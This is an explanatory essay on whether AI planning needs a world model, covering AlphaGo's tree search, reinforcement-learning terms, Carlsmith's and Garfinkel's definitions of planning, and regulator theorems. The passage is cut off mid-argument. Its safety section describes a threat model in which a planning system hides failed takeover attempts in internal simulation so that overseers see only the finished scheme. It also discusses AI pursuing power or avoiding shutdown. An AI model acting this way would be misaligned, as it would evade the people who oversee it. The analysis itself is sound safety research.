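# Does planning in AI systems require a world model and strategic awareness, however the system was trained?

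## Policies, models and training methods

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action because of its predicted consequences. Some researchers use the word only for systems that work through possible futures step by step while in use, while others apply it to any system whose output depends on predicted consequences, wherever in the system the prediction happens. The choice of definition matters in arguments about the safety of advanced AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) bases his case for concern on systems that make plans, because a capable planner could work out that power over its surroundings would help with almost any objective.

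Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), entered two programs that shared one neural network in a tournament of the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind had trained purely on games against itself, had five seconds before each move to search through positions that might follow. The other program was the network alone, which played the move it rated most probable without searching. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. The network alone reached 3,055, so it would almost never beat AlphaGo Zero. It was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

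AlphaGo Zero plans by any usual definition. Researchers disagree about whether its network plans without tree search, partly because they define planning differently and partly because they disagree about what the network's layers might be computing.

### The basic terms

Both programs are policies. A policy is a system's input-output function, which maps what the system observes to what it does. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system (the "agent") by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, which in Go is essentially the position on the board. An action is anything the agent can do next, which in Go is a legal move.

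Outside board games, the agent rarely has access to the whole state. A robot in a maze, for example, gets a camera image of a door, which may look like doors elsewhere in the maze. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's history h (everything it has observed and done so far) and its task g to a probability for each possible action, written a ~ π(· | h, g). The definition does not specify how the mapping is computed. A giant lookup table and a network with a search procedure would count as the same policy if they gave the same outputs, and much of the argument about planning concerns whether the difference in how they compute those outputs matters.

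Reward is the number that scores what happens. AlphaGo Zero received +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one, and nothing along the way. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in fifteen steps counts for 0.86, and with γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy.

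A neural network turns input into output through a stack of layers, and one run through the stack is a forward pass. The network in the tournament had 40 residual blocks, each a small group of layers, and it used all 40 whether the board was empty or in a complicated fight. Each pass gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so later computation can build on earlier computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes recurrent policies as a common remedy for incomplete observations, since the internal state can summarise the past. It adds that such policies typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent what they are uncertain about, though that behaviour can emerge when training covers the process of learning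 itself.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The two Go programs differ in their use of Monte Carlo tree search. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the name to an earlier Go program, Crazy Stone. The search builds a tree from the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. For every branch, the program stores the probability P that the network first gave the move, the number of visits N so far, and the average value Q of the positions found beneath it. Each simulation has four steps.

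1. Select. Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest Q + U, again and again, until it comes to the edge of the tree. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), so it favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried.
2. Expand. The program adds the new position to the tree, with its possible moves as fresh branches.
3. Evaluate. The network makes one forward pass on the new position. This supplies the probabilities for the fresh branches and an estimate of who is winning.
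4. Back up. The program carries that estimate back along the path it took, adds one to each visit count and recomputes each average.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1. At first the bonus for the likelier move is five times as large. After nine visits to that move and none to the other, the less likely move has twice the bonus, because 0.5/10 is 0.05 and 0.1/1 is 0.1. The next simulation then goes to the less likely move, unless the likelier move's average is high enough to make up the difference. A capture that looks excellent at first will drop in the ranking as its average falls, if simulations keep reaching a strong reply by the opponent two moves later.

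When the simulations stop, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. In the first training run, each search used 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also judged new positions by playing them out quickly to the end of the game. Silver and colleagues dropped this practice and used the network's estimate alone.

To use tree search, a program must be able to tell which position follows from each move, which the rules of Go determine exactly. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search combined with neural networks, uses "model" for anything that simulates an environment's dynamics, exactly or approximately, and counts Monte Carlo tree search as planning at decision time. MuZero, a later program, runs the same kind of search on a learned model.

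### Training with and without a model

Reinforcement learning methods are either model-based or model-free. Model-based methods use an explicit model of the environment, which the designers supply or the system learns. Model-free methods learn a policy or value estimates directly from experience.

Q-learning is the standard model-free example. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. Once trained, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate is a sort of prediction, but it is a single number for the total reward to come and doesn't specify the next state. Other model-free methods do without these estimates and adjust the policy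 directly, making actions followed by high returns more probable.

A model-based learner estimates the reward and the probability of each next state given the present state and action, written p(s′ | s, a). It can then try out actions in the model instead of the world, so it needs much less real trial and error. But a model can be accurate about the wrong things. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small model trained to predict images, which may use its capacity on the background, since that fills most of the picture, and leave little for the small moving object that determines whether the agent succeeds.

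Readers can also infer less about a finished system from the label "model-based" than they might expect, because designers use learned models in different ways. MuZero uses its model at run time, before each move. The Dreamer programs use theirs for what *Reinforcement Learning* calls background planning. The policy practises on imaginary trajectories that the model generates, and afterwards picks actions without rolling the model forward. DreamerV3, trained in this way for 17 days, was the first method to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. A third group of systems predicts the next internal state only during training, to improve the network's representations, and never uses the predictions to compare actions.

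The bare Go network is awkward to place. It searches nothing when it plays, yet search shaped it throughout. In each training position the program ran a tree search and recorded the resulting move probabilities π, and later the winner z. Training then adjusted the network's own move probabilities p and its value estimate v to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term penalises misjudging the winner and the second penalises departing from what the search recommended. So the network learned to produce in one pass an approximation of what 1,600 simulations had found. A description of its training would mention a model and a search on every line, and a description of its run time would mention neither.

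### What "world model" covers

Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists its uses for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. He notes that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also begins with the complaint that the term has no precise definition.

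The most explicit kind of world model is a hand-written simulator, such as the rules of Go in code. A learned model that is a separate component is nearly as explicit. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent divided into a large network that learned to represent and predict its environment and a small controller that learned to act using that network, so the world model is an identifiable part of the design. Some learned models predict whole images, while others predict only an internal summary that is good enough for estimating reward and value. Many video models predict what comes next without taking actions as input, so they cannot by themselves compare one action with another.

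At the other end, the world model is information spread through the weights of a network that nobody designed to contain one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets deliberately weak criteria for this case. A robot vacuum cleaner's control network meets them if it keeps track of where the robot is on a floor plan, even if nothing in the network represents what would happen if the robot turned left. The paper leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network of the kind that Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model would not necessarily meet these criteria.

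The part of a world model that matters for planning is its prediction of the effects of actions. This makes the definition in *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, more useful here. It defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on what the agent does. Such a model is explicit if it is a separate component and implicit if it is spread through a trained network. Finding that a network represents the present state can be only a small step towards showing that it has an implicit world model.

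### Looking inside a network

Researchers cannot tell from good performance whether a system has an implicit model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in noughts and crosses, but calling the table a model of the game would not help anyone. So researchers examine the network's internal activity, mostly with two tools.

The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from that activity. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the right answer is known, such as the robot's true position, records the activity at some layer, and fits a weighted sum that recovers the answer. If the weighted sum also recovers the answer on new inputs, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. The probe must be simple because a sufficiently complex one could compute the answer itself.

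A successful probe can still mislead. The information may have been readable in the raw input, so the network did not have to work it out. Language models, for instance, contain linear representations of geography, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of it. The task may also require the information directly, as a network trained to report sentiment will obviously represent sentiment. And the network may never use what the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe a layer whose activity has two parts, one containing the world model and the other feeding the rest of the network. The probe would succeed on the first part, but deleting that part would not change the output. A probe can also succeed by luck, because with thousands of dimensions, some weighted sum of them will often match a simple fact about the world.

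That is why a probe needs to be backed up by an intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron therefore has a causal effect on tone, though it does not determine which character comes next. A null result is harder to interpret because several layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, can read and rewrite the same information. Changing it at one layer may have no effect even when the network relies on it.

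This kind of intervention shows that a network uses information about the current state of its environment. Evidence of planning would also have to show that the network represents an action's consequences, and that changing this representation changes the network's choice.

The bare Go network raises four questions. The first is whether planning requires an explicit search, or whether it is enough that predicted consequences somewhere in the layers determine the output. The second is whether planning needs a world model, and whether skilled behaviour proves that a system has one. The third is whether it matters if the policy came from model-based training, model-free training or imitating people. The fourth is whether a planner will recognise instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something, such as gain power or avoid being switched off, because it helps to reach a further goal.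 On Carlsmith's account, recognising these incentives also takes strategic awareness, a model broad enough to cover people and the real world, which no Go program has.

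## What counts as planning

Whether the bare Go network plans depends first on the definition of planning. Carlsmith designed his definition to pick out the kind of thinking that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to a system's behaviour. He admits that confusion about this group of concepts is one of the most likely ways his argument could be misleading.

### Carlsmith's definition

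Carlsmith says a system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out. He thinks this is close to plain agency. He stresses planning because people will say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but few would say it is planning to.

His starting point is human. Someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. People usually describe such thinking as having two parts:

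- (a) a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, which the thinker uses to
- (b) select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, possibly a complicated one.

A traveller who books the early flight because the late one would land after the last train into town is both predicting the result of an action and using that prediction to choose what to do.

Some algorithms carry out (a) and (b) literally, for instance by searching over sequences of actions or reasoning backwards from the desired result. People may not, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle how brains work. He requires only that what happens inside the system be close enough to (a) and (b), at some level of abstraction, to justify predicting its behaviour with them in mind. He doesn't restrict the algorithm or the form of representation, and he ignores differences from a literal planner that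 don't affect those predictions.

The definition deliberately leaves out many requirements. The system need not store its objective as an explicit function or maximise expected utility (the value of outcomes weighted by their probability). Its objectives can be complicated, short-term, or different from one situation to the next. It may plan only some of the time, as people do when they plan some actions but pull a hand off a hot stove without consulting any model. It may plan only when given a task, and then only for a single action. A system that only answers questions may qualify, and so may one that plans how to divide up its own computing effort. A planner can also be made up of many parts that do not plan individually. The system need not be able to modify itself or keep learning while in use, a point that mattered in his later dispute with one of his reviewers. He also does not assume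 that it is easy to tell whether a given system is planning.

Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo as planners and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random. A forest fire brings about a certain kind of outcome fairly reliably, so it would meet some definitions of agency, but nothing in it predicts where the burning will lead.

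Carlsmith leaves open whether two systems plan, though he had plenty of their behaviour to go on. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he is unsure whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them. GPT-3, a language model trained to predict human-written text, might do something like planning as it generates text, but he thinks its outputs need not tell us directly whether it does. On his definition, then, impressive behaviour alone does not establish that a system is planning.

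A written plan is not enough either. Suppose someone gives a model like GPT-3 the opening words of a document that promises an excellent business plan, and the model writes one. Carlsmith counts this as agentic planning only if the model produces the plan in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. The model may simply be choosing each word because people tend to write such words next. A model could also plan without writing a plan, for example by choosing the start of a line in a poem based on a prediction of where the line would end up.

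If another program carries out the business plan, the language model and the program together might count as a planner even though the model alone does not, since a planner can consist of parts that do not plan. That would still depend on whether predictions about the plan's results had guided the choice of plan.

### Rival definitions

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook defines planning as any computational process that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. The process can happen at any time, so DreamerV3 plans during its imaginary practice, though not when it later acts. Under Carlsmith's definition, that practice is part of the policy's history, and whether the finished policy plans depends on what it computes when it acts.

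*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines a related term, "optimizer", as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms are one kind of optimizer. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap.

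Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, because searching helps with the task. TreeQN, one of their examples, shows what such a network could look like. It behaves like an ordinary Q-learning agent, but it computes its estimates partly by a tree search over its own internal representations of future states. TreeQN's designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar procedure without anyone designing it. The question about the bare Go network is whether it has learned such a procedure.

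"Risks from Learned Optimization" requires an explicit objective function, a requirement Carlsmith dropped partly in response to the paper. Its definition is looser than his about models. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights during training, counts as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that score well, even though it needs no model of what an action would cause. The paper also acknowledges that it assumes search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

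The word "search" is also imprecise. *Does it need to be either “pure search” or “no search”?* proposes a continuum. A program is more search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it maps its input directly to an action. Depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree to the end before trying the next, is at one end and the thermostat is at the other. A network that considered two moves and looked one step ahead would be somewhere in between, and there seems to be little reason to insist that it either is or isn't searching.

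*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the definition closest to Carlsmith's. It describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if the policy consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the present state from past observations and actions, another predicts the next state given an action, and the third predicts reward. At each time step, PlaNet does the following:

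1. It sets up a probability distribution over sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead.
2. It generates many sequences and uses the transition model to predict the trajectory that each would produce.
3. It uses the reward model to estimate the total reward along each trajectory.
4. It refines the distribution in light of these estimates.

Ngo and colleagues say that PlaNet plans towards desirable outcomes if its reward model has learned robust representations of them. They do not require a system to have separate parts like PlaNet's. A single network trained without a model could also count as planning if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activity. How far existing networks do this was an important open question when they wrote.

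So the bare Go network is the product of planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, because tree search improved it throughout training. This doesn't settle whether it plans while it plays, which on the other definitions depends on what it computes between its first and last layers.

### The dispute over AlphaGo without tree search

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, solicited reviews of his report, and he published a collection of them in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The reviewers included Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both written about risks from AI. In the margins of Garfinkel's review, he and Carlsmith disagreed about planning. After publication, they and Kokotajlo debated the issue using AlphaGo as an example.

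Garfinkel based his idea of planning loosely on the textbook one. A system can improve its policy by trying actions in the world and learning from the results, or by using a simulation to predict the results. He called the second "planning" when the simulation is in some sense internal to the system. AlphaGo's tree search qualifies. Dactyl, a robot hand that practises with a Rubik's cube in a simulator, is instead learning from simulated experience, because the simulator seems external to it. He granted that there is no firm line between the two.

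For this reason, Garfinkel could not see how a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, no matter how large it was or how long it had been trained. Such a network passes information from input to output with no loops, and it would improve only if someone updated the weights, which is learning. He was more willing to believe that recurrent networks could plan, because their behaviour can change as they get more time steps.

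Carlsmith replied that they were using different concepts. He cared about how a system decides what to do in a particular case. A fixed-weight network could in principle simulate the results of several actions as information moved through its layers, and then use those results to choose one. In his view, it would be planning even though its input-output function stayed the same.

Garfinkel then compared AlphaGo with and without tree search. With search, the program simulates the implications of different plays and uses the simulations to make better decisions. He saw no sense in which the network alone does this. With enough training it might play as well as people do, but the underlying cognition would be different. If both versions counted as planners under a less demanding definition, he no longer understood the purpose of the distinction.

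Kokotajlo agreed that the network alone was probably not running detailed simulations of different moves, but said that for all anyone knew, it could be. He expected that a bigger network trained for longer would eventually do something of the kind, because the simplest circuit that scored highly in training would be one that did. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* gives a reason for caution about this conjecture. AlphaZero does tree search because DeepMind's engineers programmed it to, not because a generic network discovered the method during training. A recurrent network can in principle emulate any algorithm, but that doesn't tell us which algorithms it will learn.

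Garfinkel also doubted Kokotajlo's conjecture. A chess player may see an obvious move, then mentally simulate games she has never played and make better and better decisions. Nobody can give the bare Go network more time in this way. He allowed that, in a loose sense, one pass through the network might do something roughly equivalent to tree search. But planning tends to take many sequential steps, and he thought eight layers were far too few for any meaningful amount of it.

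The network in the Go tournament has 40 residual blocks, so the figure of eight is too low, but the underlying worry still applies. According to a reply in the exchange, human thought runs at roughly 100 sequential steps a second, often for minutes. If each block counts as two or three steps, the whole network gets about one second's worth. The comparison is crude, because a layer can do many calculations in parallel. Still, a search of 1,600 simulations makes about 1,600 passes through the network, while the network playing alone makes one. The layers cannot copy the full search in that single pass, and at most could run a much shorter or coarser simulation.

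Another commenter objected that search adds less than Garfinkel supposed, because most of the benefit comes from the first few positions examined and training can build much of the rest into the network with reasonable resources. In the tournament, AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo points stronger than its network alone. Search therefore added a great deal for this network, though we can't tell how much of the gain came from the first few positions. The objection is also about how strong a network can become without search, and even a very strong network might not be simulating anything. The commenter's stronger point was that designers can have a network apply the same layers repeatedly, which relaxes the limit on sequential steps.

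Carlsmith then tried to distinguish his conception of planning from Garfinkel's. On his own, planning happens when something like simulation occurs and the output depends on it at least partly and in the right way. He took Garfinkel to require that the simulation improve the system's overall policy. To tell the two apart, he proposed giving the agent an input, letting it simulate and answer, and then giving it the same input again. If the agent had planned in Garfinkel's sense, the second answer could be better because of the simulating done for the first.

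### Three tests

That proposal does not fit the chess player, who improves her move during one turn, whether or not she ever sees the position again. Garfinkel's review used a similar example of someone who would take an inefficient route between several errands if she had to leave at once, but would find a better one if she had time to plan. This discussion involves three tests, and Carlsmith's restatement replaced one with another.

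A system passes the **simulation test** if its output depends, in the right way, on simulated consequences. "In the right way" excludes cases like a program that simulates ten moves and then plays the one whose simulation finishes first. Its choice depends on the simulations, but not on the consequences they predict.

The **thinking-time test** asks whether more computation on the same input improves the decision without further training.

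The **carry-over test** asks whether simulating once leaves the system better at the same input next time.

| System | Simulation test | Thinking-time test | Carry-over test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with tree search | Passes | Passes: more simulations generally give a better move | Fails in use, because the weights stay fixed; passes during training of the AlphaGo Zero version, which learns from its own searches |
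| AlphaGo's network alone | Unknown | Fails: one pass, fixed number of layers | Fails |
| Thermostat | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Giant lookup table | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Carlsmith's reading is somewhat understandable, because Garfinkel did describe planning as a process that updates a policy. But "policy" can mean two things during a search. Suppose the program always runs 1,600 simulations, and favours a capture after ten but a quiet defensive move by the end. If its policy is the move it would play at a given instant, the search has improved the policy within a single turn. If its policy is the function from positions to the moves it finally plays, the search has not changed it, because the program always plays the defensive move in that position. Garfinkel seems to have meant the first sense, but Carlsmith responded to the second.

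Carry-over is a poor requirement for planning. Someone who works out a route on Monday and has forgotten it by Tuesday still planned it on Monday. The requirement is also easy to meet. An engineer could have AlphaGo save the result of each search and resume from there whenever the same position came up. AlphaGo would then meet the requirement, but it would choose moves in essentially the same way as before. Carlsmith had already set this requirement aside in the original definition by dropping the need for learning during use.

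The thinking-time test is closer to what people usually mean by planning, but it can include systems that don't plan and exclude systems that do. A program that calculates the square root of two gets more accurate with every round of computation, yet it simulates no actions. A system limited to a fixed number of steps might use all of them to compare predicted outcomes. It would still be planning, but under a tight limit, like a person who has two seconds to decide which way to swerve.

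Researchers can run the thinking-time test without interpreting the network's activity, since they only need to vary the computation and measure the result. Garfinkel thought that large gains from extra time would be the most relevant evidence on whether planning can emerge in simple architectures. A large gain on a task where actions have distant consequences gives researchers a good reason to look for simulation, but doesn't establish that the network is simulating anything.

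The simulation test is therefore the best of the three definitions of planning. It is also the hardest to apply, which is why the table lists the bare Go network as "unknown".

### Why planning would matter for safety

Garfinkel did not think planning was tied to any particular kind of behaviour. He argued that learning alone can in principle produce any policy that planning can, given enough experience. A system that plans need not look more like an agent than one that doesn't. He therefore wanted to know what would follow from a system's use of planning.

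He considered whether planning might be a rough sign of capability. Planning helps where real experience is scarce, because simulated experience can substitute for it. But Carlsmith's argument already has a separate condition for advanced capabilities, so this interpretation would add little.

Garfinkel took more seriously the possibility that planning would let a system hide its failed attempts to take over the world. To get from cleaning houses harmlessly to competent conquest, a system trained purely by trial and error in the real world would have to pass through many policies of incompetent conquest, which overseers would notice and penalise. A system that planned could make its failed attempts inside a simulation that no human can interpret, so the people in charge might see only the finished scheme. Garfinkel thought the danger was greatest when planning had emerged unintentionally,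 since developers might not know it was taking place. More speculatively, he added that they would probably have less control over an emergent planning process than over a learning process whose scoring they can change directly.

This argument requires only that a system pass the simulation test. A system could try out twenty bad schemes internally, discard them and act on the twenty-first, all in response to one input and without remembering any of it afterwards. In one sense its policy would never have changed, since it would always have responded to that input in that way, but an overseer who had not tried that input would be just as surprised. Carlsmith made the related point, in his replies to the review, that a system can learn how to plan from ordinary trial and error and then plan to do something that training never rewarded.

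The two disagreed less about the dangers than about the definition of planning. Carlsmith agreed that carry-over adds a risk, because the system can then change its own policy without new data. He classed this with the general risks of systems that keep learning. He also agreed that a system would be more worrying if someone could improve its decisions just by turning up one setting, such as the depth of its search. A tester who gave such a system little time to think would underestimate what it could do with more. He thought such a setting was not closely connected to carry-over, since a planner might have an adjustable search depth and no memory, or a good memory and no setting that anyone could find. He still cared about planning because of its link to instrumental incentives.

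Carlsmith also disputed the claim that learning could replace planning in practice. He imagined a system that arrives on an unfamiliar planet and must build a working car from strange materials before a deadline. It could not rely on earlier experience for the answer, and it would have little time for trial and error. He found it hard to see how any system could manage this without predicting and evaluating the results of its actions. Garfinkel's claim was about what is possible with enough experience, so it can be true even if nobody could ever supply that experience for tasks like this one.

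### The lookup table

The giant lookup table fails all three tests, but it is a hard case for Carlsmith's "close enough" standard. If someone ran AlphaGo on every possible position and recorded its moves, the resulting table would play exactly as AlphaGo does. An observer who assumed that the table used a model of Go to choose good moves would predict its play perfectly. If the standard requires only successful prediction, the table counts as an agentic planner.

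In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this sort to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour. It stored a reply for every stage of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. It could converse as well as a person, but Block held that it had no intelligence of its own because its makers had done all the thinking in advance. By the same argument, AlphaGo did the planning when the Go table was filled in, and looking up a move only retrieves the result.

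Carlsmith can avoid counting the table as a planner, because his standard requires a system's internal algorithms and representations to be close enough to (a) and (b) to justify similar predictions. Retrieving an entry is not close to comparing outcomes at any useful level of abstraction. His treatment of AlphaStar supports this reading, since he would have had little reason to leave its status undecided if long and flexible strategies were enough. But he also says that he will speak of planners as actually using models, because he thinks any difference between using them and only behaving that way is not predictively relevant. These two statements are in tension, because for the table that difference is large and predictions still succeed.

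The difference between planning a move and looking it up in a table may not matter for safety. Two systems that behave identically on every possible input do the same amount of harm. If a lookup table's entry for some situation is to disable its overseers, the table is as dangerous in that situation as a planner that works out the same move.

In practice, nobody sees a system's behaviour on every possible input. Developers test a sample and must guess the rest, largely from what they know of the mechanism. For example, a planner and a table that holds only the moves recorded in one set of mazes could both score perfectly on those mazes. If a wall is then moved, the table either has no entry or sends the agent into the wall, while a planner whose model includes the new wall will look for another way round.

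Hubinger and colleagues give an example with the same structure, but about objectives. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to aim for doors or for red things, and we cannot tell which from its training record. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that aims for doors goes to the door, while one that aims for red things competently makes its way to something red. Hubinger and colleagues expect an agent to pursue its objective more reliably in unfamiliar conditions if it searches for actions that serve that objective, because it computes its behaviour directly from the objective.

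Knowing the mechanism also helps people predict the effect of a repair. Ngo and colleagues point out that in a system like PlaNet, a better transition model should reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A developer who had only a record of past behaviour could not foresee this.

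None of this applies to a lookup table that is complete. It already has an entry for every possible input, so knowing its mechanism would not help predict its behaviour. But a complete table for a game like Go could exist only in a thought experiment. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, counting illegal ones, and no physical object could store a move for each. A trained network has far fewer weights than that, so it has to compute its answers in some more general way.

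For a real network, the more likely alternative to planning is a large collection of learned rules of thumb, such as answering a certain shape of stones with a certain move. This is harder to distinguish from planning. Carlsmith observes that all complex cognition consists of many simple steps, so finding rules of thumb inside a network does not show that it isn't planning. A researcher would have to find out whether the rules combine into predictions about what different moves would lead to, and whether those predictions determine the move.

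## Whether capable behaviour implies a world model

Behaviour alone can sometimes show that a system contains predictions, which avoids the slow work of searching its internal activity for them. Success at a single task can't show this, because the system might have memorised the answers. Success at a wide range of goals is better evidence, and under certain conditions it is proof.

That proof concerns the claim that competence implies a world model, and it covers only certain agents in certain environments. The claim is easily confused with two others. One is that planning uses a world model, which is true by most definitions, since choosing an action for its predicted consequences requires a prediction. The other is that a system with a world model must plan, which is false. A flight simulator predicts what would follow from any movement of the controls, but it doesn't choose which movement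 to make.

### Brooks's case for acting without models

In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He thought agents could behave intelligently by continually perceiving and acting, without any explicit representation of their surroundings. A robot that turns away from whatever is in front of it can look again a moment later, so a stored map would add little and might be out of date.

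Brooks was attacking a particular kind of model. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical study that shares its title with his essay, quotes him as saying that traditional AI had come to expect an objective model of the world, with separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time. It also quotes him as saying that critics often faulted the essay for advocating no representation at all.

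Brooks's position has held up well in some respects. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated or robotic creatures, have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that model-free agents which generalise across many tasks have largely supported Brooks's view, but they prove that any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. The first well-known attempt at such a proof is much older.

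### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who controls a complex system has to model it. Engineers had previously treated modelling as one option among several. The paper has been cited over 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

In their setup, a regulator responds to a system, and the two together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The system includes the movements of the bird and the gun, the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call the state of the system S, the regulator's response R and the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

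H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

This is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

In any given state of the system, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability to the response with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy, which an optimal regulator has already minimised. The regulator can therefore use just one response in each state without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from the system's states to responses, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that other optimal regulators are not models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

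The standard complaint about Conant and Ashby's result is that "model" means very little in it. Someone who carries an umbrella every day stays dry whatever the weather. This habit counts as a model of the weather by their standard, because the outcome never varies and the response is a function of the weather, though a constant one. Richens and colleagues make the same objection about constant functions, and they do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

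In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that a regulator which just copied the system's state would also qualify, however complex the system was. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, so it has nothing left to reconstruct. He argues that Conant and Ashby prove only that a noise-free optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it, even if the regulator does no reconstructing itself.

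In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It first receives data about the system, of which it can keep only a summary. Later information determines which of many decision problems it faces, and it must then act on the summary and the new information. The summary must be as small as possible while still allowing the best decision in every problem. If any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one problem, the summary must contain exactly the probability of each possible state of the system, given the original data. Similarly, a ship's navigator who could take notes from a weather report only before learning the destination would have to record whatever might matter on any route.

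This result is much stronger, because the summary has to exist inside the regulator between the two rounds. But the summary is a belief about the system's state, and need not include how different actions would affect the system. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues is instead about how an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task, which leaves more room for doubt about what is inside the agent.

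### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The 2025 theorem also depends on a variety of tasks, but it shows that the effects of actions can be recovered. The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action and never changes. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

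The agent receives a goal and no reward. The goal might be to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so a ten-step repair has depth ten.

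The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means that the current goal is part of its input. Richens and colleagues assume that it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same history and goal. They assume nothing about its training, its internal structure or its rationality. They require only that it be competent, which they express as a regret bound. For every goal ψ of depth up to n,

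P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves ψ)

The failure rate, δ, is between 0 and 1. If the best possible policy would complete a repair half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must complete it at least 40% of the time.

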